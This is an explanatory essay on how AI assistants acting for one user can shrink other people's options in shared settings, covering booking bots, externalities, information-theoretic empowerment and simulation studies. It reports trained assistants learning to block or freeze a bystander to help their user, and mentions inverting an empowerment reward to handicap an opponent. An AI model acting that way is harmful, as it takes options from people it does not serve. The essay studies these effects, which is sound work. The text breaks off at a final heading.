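# How an assistant that serves one user affects other people's options in a shared environment

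## Users, bystanders and the ways one person's help can cost another

A personal AI assistant acts for one person, but usually in an environment that other people share. For example, it reserves rooms on a shared office calendar or answers advertisements that other people are also reading. What it secures for its user can reduce other people's options, even when no one acts maliciously or makes a mistake.

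*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that optimizes a manager's calendar. It keeps reserving the few meeting rooms and the preferred time slots, so the rest of the team finds it harder to arrange its own work. This can happen without the assistant intending to interfere. It may treat the colleagues' lost flexibility as part of the surroundings, and it often has no information about what they were trying to do.

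### The people involved

The manager is the *user*, the person the assistant is there to help. *Principal* is a broader term for anyone on whose behalf an assistant acts. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) use the term for firms as well as consumers in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics paper on AI agents in markets. An assistant can have several principals. If the same program scheduled meetings for the whole team, each member would be a principal.

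As things stand, the colleagues are *bystanders*, because the assistant affects them but does not serve them. A *counterparty* is the person or agent on the other side of a deal. If the assistant gives up on the office and rents a conference room from a hotel, the hotel is a counterparty and can ask for more money or refuse the booking. A colleague who finds every room taken has no such choice, and Yang and colleagues stress that bystanders never consented to the system's effects on them.

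The room calendar is a *shared environment*, meaning any place, system or market in which one party's actions change what others can do. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. For example, the scheduling assistant's policy might be to reserve any room that comes free between ten and noon. A single reservation does little damage, but the team has trouble when the assistant follows this policy every day for months. The way to judge the policy is to compare the team's position under it with their position under a different one. Yang and colleagues make this comparison in terms of empowerment, roughly how far a person's own actions determine what happens next.

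### Real losses and price changes

Economists would call what happens to the team an *externality*, an effect of an action on someone whose interests did not enter the decision. Yang and colleagues use the term in this sense. They train their simulated assistants on the user's interests alone and check afterwards how the bystander was affected. Externalities can be good or bad, and they also come in two kinds that economists treat very differently.

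The lost meeting room is a real externality because the team cannot use the room when the manager holds it at ten o'clock, and no one is paid in exchange. A *pecuniary externality*, by contrast, works only through prices, so one party's loss is another's gain.

A hypothetical sale of a used bicycle shows why the difference matters. The seller is asking $120 but would accept anything above $100. A neighbor who would pay up to $180 is about to buy it. The neighbor's *surplus*, the gain from a deal compared with no deal, would be $60, and the seller's would be $20. Then an assistant finds the listing for a user who would pay up to $250. The two buyers bid against each other until the neighbor drops out at $180. The neighbor loses the $60 surplus, the seller gains $60 because the price rose from $120 to $180, and the user gains $70. The total surplus rises from $80 to $150.

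The result reverses if the seller sticks to $120 and sells to whoever writes first. This time the user values the bicycle at only $130, but the assistant replies within a second and gets it. The user gains $10, the seller still gains $20, and the neighbor loses $60 with no matching gain for anyone else. Total surplus falls from $80 to $30. With bidding, the user would have stopped at $130 and the neighbor would have bought the bicycle.

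In the first sale, the price made the user take account of the neighbor, since winning meant paying as much as the neighbor was willing to give. Nothing in the second sale made the user do this. This difference is the main reason economists usually see a case for intervention in real externalities but not in pecuniary ones. Almost every purchase moves some price a little, so a rule against moving prices would prohibit almost all trade.

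The argument has limits. It counts a dollar the same whoever holds it, but a landlord's higher rent doesn't help the tenant whom a rival's assistant outbid for the flat. It also assumes competitive markets and well-informed traders. Where one side has market power or knows much more than the other, a price change can reduce the total benefit as well as redistribute it. And many things people now ask assistants to get have no price that adjusts to demand. Offices give meeting rooms to whoever books first, and most restaurants do the same with tables, so these cases are closer to the second bicycle sale than to the first.

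### Four channels of loss

**Occupying what others need.** An assistant can take up something, such as a doorway or an hour on a calendar, that others then cannot use. The scheduling assistant does this, and so does a nurse's robotic assistant that gets in a patient's way, another of Yang and colleagues' examples. The loss is worse when the user does not use what the assistant has reserved. InternetUA's *У Британії ШІ-боти телефонують у ресторани та бронюють столики* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian story about AI bookings in Britain, reports this complaint from a concierge who books tables at top restaurants for celebrities. The concierge said that when an app makes the booking, the restaurant knows nothing about the guest, who may not come at all. If the table stays empty, the restaurant loses money and another diner misses an evening out, while the user gains only the freedom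 to change plans.

When an assistant bargains or bids for its user, the loser is a counterparty who gets worse terms or a rival who drops out. Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, negotiates for its user as well as booking and buying (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). OpenAI's competing assistants, called Dots, do something similar on a small scale. One sample task in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is to notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. If the refund goes through, $300 moves from the store to the user.

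Agents may also shift bargaining power more widely. Most people buy a home perhaps once a decade and face professionals who trade every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent drawing on millions of transactions could give an ordinary user the negotiating power of a frequent trader. This would help a buyer facing a professional, but it could put a private seller without such an agent at a disadvantage.

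**Crowding a shared resource.** Here the harm comes from the volume of actions, since no single one takes anything that others would miss. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which software has made so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times as many as in previous years. Each applicant has a good reason to use the software, but applicants and employers together can still end up worse off, because recruiters have no more time to read the extra applications.

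According to the paper, people want agents because they lower *transaction costs*, the effort and expense of finding a deal, agreeing on it and checking that the other side keeps to it. This helps to explain the crowding. Agents make old tasks easier, but people also use them for tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, since an agent can ask for many quotes at once and carry on through repeated failures. Someone has to deal with each extra request. Shahidi and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithmic help with application essays raises hiring rates significantly. This benefits the applicants who get the help, but if the number of vacancies stays the same, it reduces other applicants' chances.

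An assistant can also act directly on another person, changing what they can do without taking any room or table. In one version of Yang and colleagues' simulations, the assistant could freeze the bystander in place for three time steps. In an office, a scheduling assistant with administrator rights could cancel a colleague's booking or remove their access to the calendar. Yang and colleagues also mention a developer's coding assistant that suggests infrastructure changes and unintentionally breaks other developers' workflows. This is a borderline case of direct action, because the assistant alters a system and affects the other developers only because they depend on it.

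A single behavior can affect other people in more than one way. InternetUA reports that the booking platform Resy banned bots after agents caused chaos in American restaurants. Such bots can refresh a page thousands of times, which crowds the website, and reserve every available table at once, which leaves none for other diners. If someone then resold those reservations, diners would also have to bid for what used to be free.

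### Help that spills over

Helping one user sometimes benefits others too. In another of OpenAI's sample tasks, a Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event its user is organizing and helps rearrange the shifts. The volunteers also benefit if the new shifts suit them. The manager's assistant could likewise help others by releasing a room as soon as a meeting is cancelled.

In Yang and colleagues' theory, some actions help both the user and the bystander, some help the user and harm nobody, and others harm the bystander. The bystander ends up worse off only if the assistant chooses harmful actions often enough to outweigh the rest. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't determine whether bystanders are worse off. An office with a fixed number of rooms can be a tolerable or a miserable place to work, depending on the assistant's policy.

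An objective that leaves other people out misses the benefits to them as well as the harms. If the assistant's objective includes only the manager's convenience, the assistant has no reason to release the unused room and one reason to keep it, because the manager might still want it.

### Breaking the rules and obeying them

Much of the public argument about booking bots is about breaking rules, such as Resy's ban. New York began regulating services that use bots to book coveted tables in 2024, and Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, asks how the newer AI reservation apps fit with that regulation. When an assistant breaks a rule, the remedy is at least easy to name, even if catching the offender is hard.

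Other cases involve no breach. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, takes telephone bookings every day from eleven in the morning. InternetUA relays his account of a caller who sounded exactly like a human but somehow not quite right. When Strauss asked whether it was a bot, it confirmed that it was an AI booking process. He argued with it and asked it never to call again. Yet it had used the ordinary booking line and answered a direct question truthfully. If such an assistant gets the last table, the next caller loses it even though the assistant behaved correctly.

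The manager's assistant is in the same position. Suppose the office's only rule is that anyone may reserve any free room, and the assistant always follows it. The rule worked well enough when each reservation took somebody a minute, because people did not bother to reserve rooms they probably would not need. That effort helped ration the rooms, although it was not part of the rule. Once an assistant makes the reservations, the effort disappears and the rule stays the same. The office would have to change the rule, or someone would have to change what the assistant aims at or whom it serves. Better enforcement would not help, because the assistant already follows the rule.

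### Personal agents in late 2026

Until recently this question was mostly about imagined systems. Meta's Muse became available in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the two countries had set it up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them, or around 2.5 million, use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is above $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it will earn more as Muse buys more.

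People may set up an agent without relying on it. Some weeks after Muse launched, just over 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it extended them to the $20 plan and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI tests its models on chores such as ordering groceries and finding and booking classes. Popular classes have limited places, so booking one for a user can leave someone else without a place.

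Adoption is nevertheless uneven. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* describes near-zero use of agents on those three services. Restaurants have seen more of an effect this autumn. In the United States, Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, wondered whether a regular person can still get a hard-to-get reservation. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) found British operators struggling with automated requests as Muse launched there. These reports are compatible because a ride service with many drivers can absorb a few thousand agents unnoticed, while a few dozen may affect bookings at a small restaurant.

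Some owners are thinking of giving up online booking. Strauss would gladly do so if that were possible, InternetUA reports, and Jeremy King, who owns several London restaurants, is open to new technology but says they will have to go back to doing without it if it starts to work against them. Diners who book online without an agent would then lose that option too.

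## Measuring how many outcomes a person can reach

The manager's scheduling assistant lacks information about what the rest of the team wants to do next week, and the team may not know yet. Any measure of what the colleagues lose therefore has to work without a list of their goals. Empowerment does, because it depends only on how much a person's actions affect what happens later.

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure with animals and robots in mind. They sought a single quantity that underlies several things living creatures pursue. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around and reproduce, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Each increases the creature's potential control over its surroundings, which the paper measures using information theory, the mathematics of communication.

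### Influence in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. With four equally likely outcomes, the uncertainty is two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one occurred. When outcomes have unequal probabilities, the uncertainty is the average of log₂(1/p), weighted by each outcome's probability p. This average is called *entropy* and written H.

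*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a person's action A and the later state of the world S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning what the person did. The second is the average uncertainty that remains after learning this.

Suppose a person switches a lamp to "on" and "off" equally often. If the switch always works, knowing the person's choice removes the full bit of uncertainty about whether the lamp is on, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a loose wire reverses the result one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the fault is so bad that the lamp goes on and off at random, the lamp is still on half the time, but the person has no influence over when, so the mutual information is zero.

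Klyubin and colleagues treat a sequence of actions as a message and the state some steps later as the message received. They define empowerment as the capacity of this channel, which is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

E = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions of A

In their version, S is what the agent's sensors register, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore describes empowerment as a combination of control and observation. Later work on assistants mostly uses the state of the world itself as S.

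### An example with four directions

Suppose a person stands on a floor tile and steps north, south, east or west, each with probability one quarter. A step towards a blocked side leaves them where they are. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information calculated with the probabilities the person actually uses, here one quarter for each direction. The maximum is the highest mutual information that any choice of probabilities would give.

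| Sides blocked | Possible end positions | Effective empowerment (bits) | Maximum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the person's choice of step is random on this floor. The step determines the end position, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the end positions. With two sides blocked, the person reaches each open tile a quarter of the time and stays put half the time, so the entropy is ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. The maximum is higher, at log₂ 3 or 1.58 bits, because the analyst can choose step probabilities that make all three end positions equally likely.

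The first wall lowers neither measure. The person can no longer move north but can now stand still, so there are still four possible outcomes. This result depends on which actions the analyst lists. If standing still had been a fifth action from the start, the first wall would have reduced effective empowerment from 2.32 to 1.92 bits and the maximum from 2.32 to 2 bits.

The choice between the two versions matters more when people's habits heavily favor some outcomes. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks each action equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, although the agent has two distinct options. The maximum is 1 bit, which is why they prefer it. But the maximum also counts options people would never use or have never noticed.

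Effective empowerment has the opposite fault, because someone who always steps north scores zero however open the floor is. But researchers can estimate it from recorded behavior without working out what every other way of behaving would have achieved. Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment for both the user and the bystander, and the loss they report for a bystander is the difference between two effective empowerment values.

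Objects also affect how many outcomes an agent can reach. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues place an agent on an endless grid where it can step in four directions or stay still. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, which is 5.93 bits. Standing next to a box it cannot move reduces this to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box is in the way. A box it can push raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also change where the box ends up.

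### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that can raise someone's empowerment may be able to help them without knowing what they want. Earlier research on assistance mostly tried to infer the person's goal from their behavior and then work towards it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) showed how this can go wrong. In its simulation, a person starts in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and the assistant can move the blocks. When the assistant had two possible goals to choose from and one was right, the person always reached it, in 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the assistant's list, the success rate fell to 55 percent. It was 50 percent when the assistant treated every space as a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information,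 and neither made further progress.

An assistant that instead maximized empowerment, measured as the number of distinct positions in which the person and the blocks could end up, succeeded in all 100 trials. It took longer, 4.8 steps on average, because its objective didn't favor clearing the most direct route first. Empowerment was therefore safer unless the assistant had a short and correct list of possible goals, in which case guessing the goal worked better.

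Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot sharing the controls. Computing empowerment was too slow for live play, so they simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. People landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent of the time with one that also received a bonus for this variety. Training also rewarded both copilots for successful landings, although neither could see the landing site, so the experiment doesn't show what the bonus would achieve alone. Copilots with too large a bonus overrode the pilot and hovered, which is some evidence of its effect alone.

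Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, simplified the measure. Their basic version counts the states that another agent can reach within a given number of steps, which they call the agent's "choice". A helper can estimate this by watching where the other agent goes, without a simulator or a list of that agent's actions. A second version uses the entropy of the later states, which accounts for how likely each one is. If the environment contains no randomness, this version equals effective empowerment.

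For their larger experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a shortcut: they measured an agent's choice by the entropy of its next move. In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper trained only to increase its partner's choice did about as well as one trained on the partner's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained to increase their partner's choice protected it better than helpers trained on the partner's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because choice gave the helpers feedback at every moment, whereas the reward changed only when a pursuer caught the partner.

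Counting or simulating futures becomes impractical in a complicated environment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues instead train neural networks to estimate how likely a later state is, once with knowledge of the person's current action and once without it. If knowing the action changes the estimate a lot, the person has a lot of influence. The average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the mutual information, and the assistant receives an estimate of it as its reward.

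Myers and colleagues tested this method with simulated people. On the block-moving task with two obstacles, it eventually matched Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With five to ten obstacles, it did better, while the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the team scored 91 with this method, 69 with a random assistant and 39 with an assistant that tried to infer the person's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were much closer, at 8.4, 6.0 and 6.0 respectively.

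The paper also proves that the square root of a person's effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward they obtain, so high empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward. The proof assumes a long time horizon, an environment where every state is reachable, and that the goals people might have are spread evenly over all the states. The result depends mostly on the last assumption. More influence helps on average if a person might want anything, but an assistant can infer little from this about a particular user with one specific goal.

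More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant, starting from the observation that programmers have little influence while typing routine code because anyone could predict what comes next. Their method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is in existing programs. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation that stays above a set probability and then stop, so that the programmer takes over when there is a real decision to make.

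In a study with 18 programmers solving competition-style problems, 78 percent preferred this assistant to one that suggested up to 20 tokens, or word fragments, of code. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions and 6.2 percent of the other's, and afterwards deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. These results support stopping at decision points. They are weaker evidence about empowerment, because the method uses predictability as a rough upper limit on how much influence the next piece of text could have, and doesn't estimate how many outcomes a programmer can reach.

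### Reachable states and average power

On the tiled floor, the maximum mutual information is the logarithm of the number of end positions, so simply counting the states a person can reach would work equally well. The two measures differ when chance or another party decides the outcome. Suppose the office calendar has four rooms, and the manager's assistant gives each colleague one of them at random every morning, whatever they request. A colleague can still end up in any of the four rooms, and the entropy of the outcome is still two bits, but the mutual information is zero because the requests have no effect. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring empowerment. A count of accessible states may not change when an assistant takes over the choice among them.

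Turner and colleagues (2019) proposed another measure, POWER, which Franzmeyer and colleagues summarize. POWER is the average value that a perfectly rational agent could obtain from a given state across many possible goals, each expressed as a reward function. It leaves out the reward of the state itself.

In a one-step version for the tiled floor, every tile, including the one the person stands on, has a random value between 0 and 1, and the person moves to the best end position available. With m end positions, the best value averages m/(m + 1). As the number of blocked sides rises from zero to four, the average is 0.8, 0.8, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5. Here too, blocking the first side does not lower the average. But if that side is the north one, a person who wanted the north tile in particular can no longer reach it, and the average does not reflect this.

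POWER is more directly connected to what people want than a count of states is, but someone has to decide which goals to average over and how much weight to give each. It also assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action, which overstates what a tired person using a complicated booking system can do.

Turner and colleagues proved a result that also supports the other measures. If one action leads to a set of possible futures and another leads to a similar set plus additional futures, then under certain symmetry conditions the second action is better for most reward functions. Franzmeyer and colleagues use this result to justify increasing choice for someone whose goals are unknown, but they acknowledge that it guarantees nothing for any single person.

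### Options and welfare

Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that their measure, empowerment, ignores usefulness. They gave the example of an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. This ability increases the animal's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, raise a serious objection to building assistants that maximize empowerment. They compare two interfaces that an assistant could offer a person who has four possible goals and three time steps. The first is a board of seven useless switches that blocks all four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second lets the person reach any one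 of the goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would choose the useless board, and adding more switches would widen the gap without limit.

The example is a much stronger objection to the maximum than to effective empowerment. Someone who only pursues their goals never touches the switches, so the board gives them zero bits of effective empowerment. The working interface gives them two bits if the four goals are equally likely and they go straight for whichever one they have. Myers and colleagues make a similar argument for their version, that it reflects how people actually behave.

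Effective empowerment can miss the loss of an option that a person has already stopped using. If a colleague gave up on booking the good meeting rooms months ago, the measure will not fall any further when the manager's assistant takes them permanently. It can also count indecision as influence. On an open floor, a person who wanders at random scores two bits and one who knows where they are going scores zero, unless the calculation also covers the other goals the second person might have had.

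Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs only in contrived cases. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states both by empowerment and by a score based on how often people could attain their goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable guide in ordinary conditions but an unreliable way to pick the best state. It may well be a worse guide in real systems, because every outcome in these environments was also a possible goal, which ruled out useless switches.

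A measure of how many outcomes a person can reach depends on its time horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. If the horizon is short, blocking a place the person couldn't reach within those steps has little effect on the measure. In one of the grids that Franzmeyer and colleagues built, the other agent's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some helpers with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because the corridor offered few immediate choices. With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper kept out of the way. But a longer horizon doesn't always help. The method of Du and colleagues left the same corridor open when it looked one step ahead and blocked it when it looked three or twelve steps ahead. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this happened because the method's approximation mixes the helper's own options with those of the agent it is meant to help.

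An analyst studying an office would have to choose the period over which to measure the outcomes a person can reach. One reservation may be decisive within an hour but hardly matters over a month, although a standing weekly reservation does matter over that longer period.

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has far fewer places to go on vacation after having a child. An assistant that protected the family's options would be working against what the family wanted most. The hovering copilot made the same mistake, since landing ends the flight and rules out all the other places the lander could have gone.

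Some people also seem content to hand over control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with the AI assistant Claude, flagging potential disempowerment instead of calculating it in bits. Users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. The paper leaves open whether this reflects short-term satisfaction that people would later regret or a lasting wish to defer. Either way, a person's approval and their degree of control are separate things to measure. More control for one person is also not always good for everyone else. *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an empowered user may be planning an attack, and that a person who has information about themselves erased reduces what others can find.

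One response is to put goals back into the measure. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham treat power as the ability to pursue many different goals and regard it as essential to wellbeing. For each goal on a list, the analyst estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, then combines the probabilities into one score. The useless switchboard gets the lowest possible score because all four probabilities are zero. A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), accounts for people's limited rationality, mistaken beliefs and social norms, and gives extra weight to those with little power. It does not examine how one person's power affects what another can attain, which is the relevant question in a shared office.

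Somebody has to write the list of goals, which brings back the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system maximizing such a score could game the choice of goals, and they do not recommend any of the measures they compare as a safe objective by itself.

Most of these objections concern maximizing empowerment, but a measure can be useful without being a good target. Klyubin and colleagues qualified their own principle, summarizing it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". If a colleague's influence over the room calendar drops from two bits to half a bit after the manager gets an assistant, that is a reason to find out what happened, even though nobody would want the assistant to maximize the figure. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites studies in which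 people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration and performed better when it was high. So empowerment does seem to correspond to something people notice, at least when they have a task to do.

Someone has to decide whose empowerment an assistant should increase. The assistants that Myers and colleagues trained had only one person to help, but the researchers caution that developers should choose carefully whom to empower, because power has been distributed unequally in the past. They add that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that minimizes a person's empowerment, which someone could use to handicap a political opponent.

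## How help for one user takes options from a bystander

When an assistant gives one person more control over a shared place, the others there may end up with less. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner first reported this in a 2025 conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. The abstract was about caregiving, where assistive machines often work near relatives and carers as well as the person they serve. A full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, followed in November 2025. In 2026 the team, now with Claire Jie Zhang, revised it as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The new title is broader because the revision also tests an assistant that pursues the user's actual goal. In one case, that assistant did far more harm than one that maximized empowerment.

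### Comparing two policies

In the model, a user, a bystander and an assistant all act simultaneously at each step. The user and the bystander each earn a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal, and their goals may be the same or different. Neither person's reward depends on the other's, so any conflict between them comes from the space they share and from what the assistant does to it.

To decide whether the assistant harms the bystander, Yang and colleagues compare its policy with a reference policy, meaning some other way the assistant could have behaved. Let J(π) be the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over an episode, when the assistant follows policy π. Bystander disempowerment is then

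J(reference policy) − J(assistant's policy)

A positive number means the bystander would have had more influence over their own future under the reference policy, which in the experiments is an assistant that chooses its actions at random. Since the definition uses totals, an assistant that briefly blocks a doorway and then improves the bystander's position may cause no disempowerment overall.

### Tradeoff actions and the theorem

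Yang and colleagues call an action a *local tradeoff action* if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's in the current situation. An example is pushing a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's. Under their theorem, an assistant disempowers the bystander if it systematically chooses such actions, so that the bystander loses more empowerment from them than it gains from the assistant's other actions.

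We can compare the two assistants by replacing the reference assistant with the trained one a step at a time. At first, the trained assistant takes only the first step, and the reference assistant takes the rest. The resulting change in the bystander's expected total empowerment includes later effects, because a box left in a doorway keeps blocking it. Then the trained assistant takes the second step too, and so on until it takes every step in the episode. These changes add up to the difference in the bystander's expected total between the two policies. If they are negative on average, the bystander has lost empowerment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, call this identity the performance difference lemma.

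Suppose an assistant makes 20 choices in an episode. Six are tradeoff actions that each take 0.3 bits from the bystander, four help both people and give the bystander 0.2 bits each, and ten don't affect the bystander. The bystander loses 1.8 bits and gains 0.8, ending up 1 bit worse off. If four of the tradeoff actions had been neutral instead, the bystander would have gained 0.2 bits overall.

The theorem assumes that the assistant's choices take more from the bystander than they give, and from there it is a very short step to the conclusion that the bystander loses. It doesn't show that an assistant trained to help its user will make such choices, or how often an environment allows them. It does help with diagnosis, because an investigator can check the assistant's decisions one by one to find which caused the loss.

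An objective that covers only the user creates less incentive for harm than it may seem to. It gives the assistant a reason to choose an action that helps the user and harms a bystander over doing nothing. But if a harmless action would help the user equally, the objective gives no reason to choose either one over the other. Whether the bystander suffers can then depend on which of the two the assistant happened to learn.

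### The simulated worlds

The experiments take place in Disempower-Grid, open-source software for building small simulated worlds. In the revised study, each world is a five-by-five grid of tiles with walls and boxes, and the assistant can move the boxes. An episode lasts 50 steps, and each assistant trains for 1.25 million steps. Training takes about three minutes on one graphics card, so other researchers could repeat the work with little computing power.

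The simulated people do not learn during this training. In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues trained the user and the bystander beforehand, alongside an assistant that acted at random, then fixed their behavior. In the revision, both people follow A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route to a goal.

A program generates the layouts randomly within limits. It puts the user in a spot with few open tiles around it and places boxes there to shut the user in. It keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest route and discards any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal. This makes sense in a study of assistance, because a user who can already go anywhere needs little help. But it also means that the user starts with few options to lose, while the bystander has a clear route that the assistant can obstruct. The study's percentages describe layouts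 of this kind and don't estimate how often assistants harm bystanders in general.

How the software estimates empowerment also matters. To score a person's position, it has that person take one action and then lets everybody move at random for the rest of the horizon. It records where the person ends up and repeats this many times for each action. The more the final position depends on the first action, the higher the score.

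With a horizon of three steps, a person chooses one move and then makes two random ones, which reduce the first move's influence on where they end up. On an endless open floor, if they can step in four directions or stand still, they have log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of influence over where they are one step later. After two more random steps, the first choice gives them only 0.71 bits. If they planned all three steps, they could reach 25 different tiles, which would give them 4.64 bits.

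"Everybody" includes the assistant. If a trained assistant has left a box in a doorway and will never move it, the estimate still allows for the assistant moving it, so the score may understate how badly the bystander is stuck.

### How often the bystander lost

For the first version, Yang and colleagues designed the layouts by hand around a hallway that only one player could pass through at a time. They tried four levels of assistant capability and, at each level, four objectives that increased the user's options regardless of what the user wanted. The bystander lost empowerment in every combination.

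| What the assistant could do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into the bystander's way and left it there |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | It helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without being on the grid | It disempowered the bystander, although it couldn't stand in anyone's way |
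| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more as training went on |

The results for the assistant that could only push boxes are evidence against the idea that a weaker assistant is safer. Removing its ability to pull reduced the help it gave more than the harm it did. Some mistakes also became permanent, because once the assistant had pushed a box against a wall, it could not pull the box back.

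Yang and colleagues then varied the push-and-pull layout by moving the goals and a key that people had to collect first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 variations. In the other four, a goal lay in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box there. The bystander's loss therefore depended little on what the two people wanted. But the walls, boxes and starting positions were the same every time, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such layouts are.

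The revised study addressed this with 400 random layouts, again with four levels of capability. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of environments, the range that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite. This is much lower than 106 out of 110, so the hand-designed room made the problem look more common than it is, even among layouts where the user starts shut in.

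The other objective in the revised study was to make the user likely to reach their goal. This is the best case for goal inference, because the assistant observes the goal instead of guessing it. The two objectives' results differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. In that setting, the assistant that pursued the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of environments, and the one that maximized empowerment did so in 27 percent. These were the highest and lowest rates in the study.

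Part of the explanation is probably that freezing the bystander helps an assistant that only has to get the user to a particular tile more than it helps one that maximizes the user's empowerment. For the first assistant, the bystander is a moving obstacle who may step into the route at any time, and freezing them away from the route removes that risk with little downside. The second assistant gains less because a frozen bystander still occupies a tile the user could otherwise reach. It also gives up a chance to move a box whenever it spends a step freezing someone.

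The reference policy probably widens the gap as well. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so for no reason. If freezing is one of eight possible actions and each freeze lasts three steps, the bystander can't move for about a third of the time. An assistant that seldom freezes anyone can seem good for the bystander compared with the random one, even if it regularly gets in their way, while one that freezes them constantly is worse than the random one almost everywhere.

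An assistant with an empowerment objective can still freeze a bystander, as the first version showed. In a tight space, a moving bystander makes the user's position depend less on the user's own choices, so holding the bystander still can increase the user's empowerment.

These percentages count environments, so they measure how often a bystander lost options but not how much the bystander lost. The 96 percent figure is also a strong argument against blaming the problem on vague objectives, because this assistant had a specific and correct goal for the right person, and that goal gave it a reason to move someone else out of the way.

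### Four ways to lose

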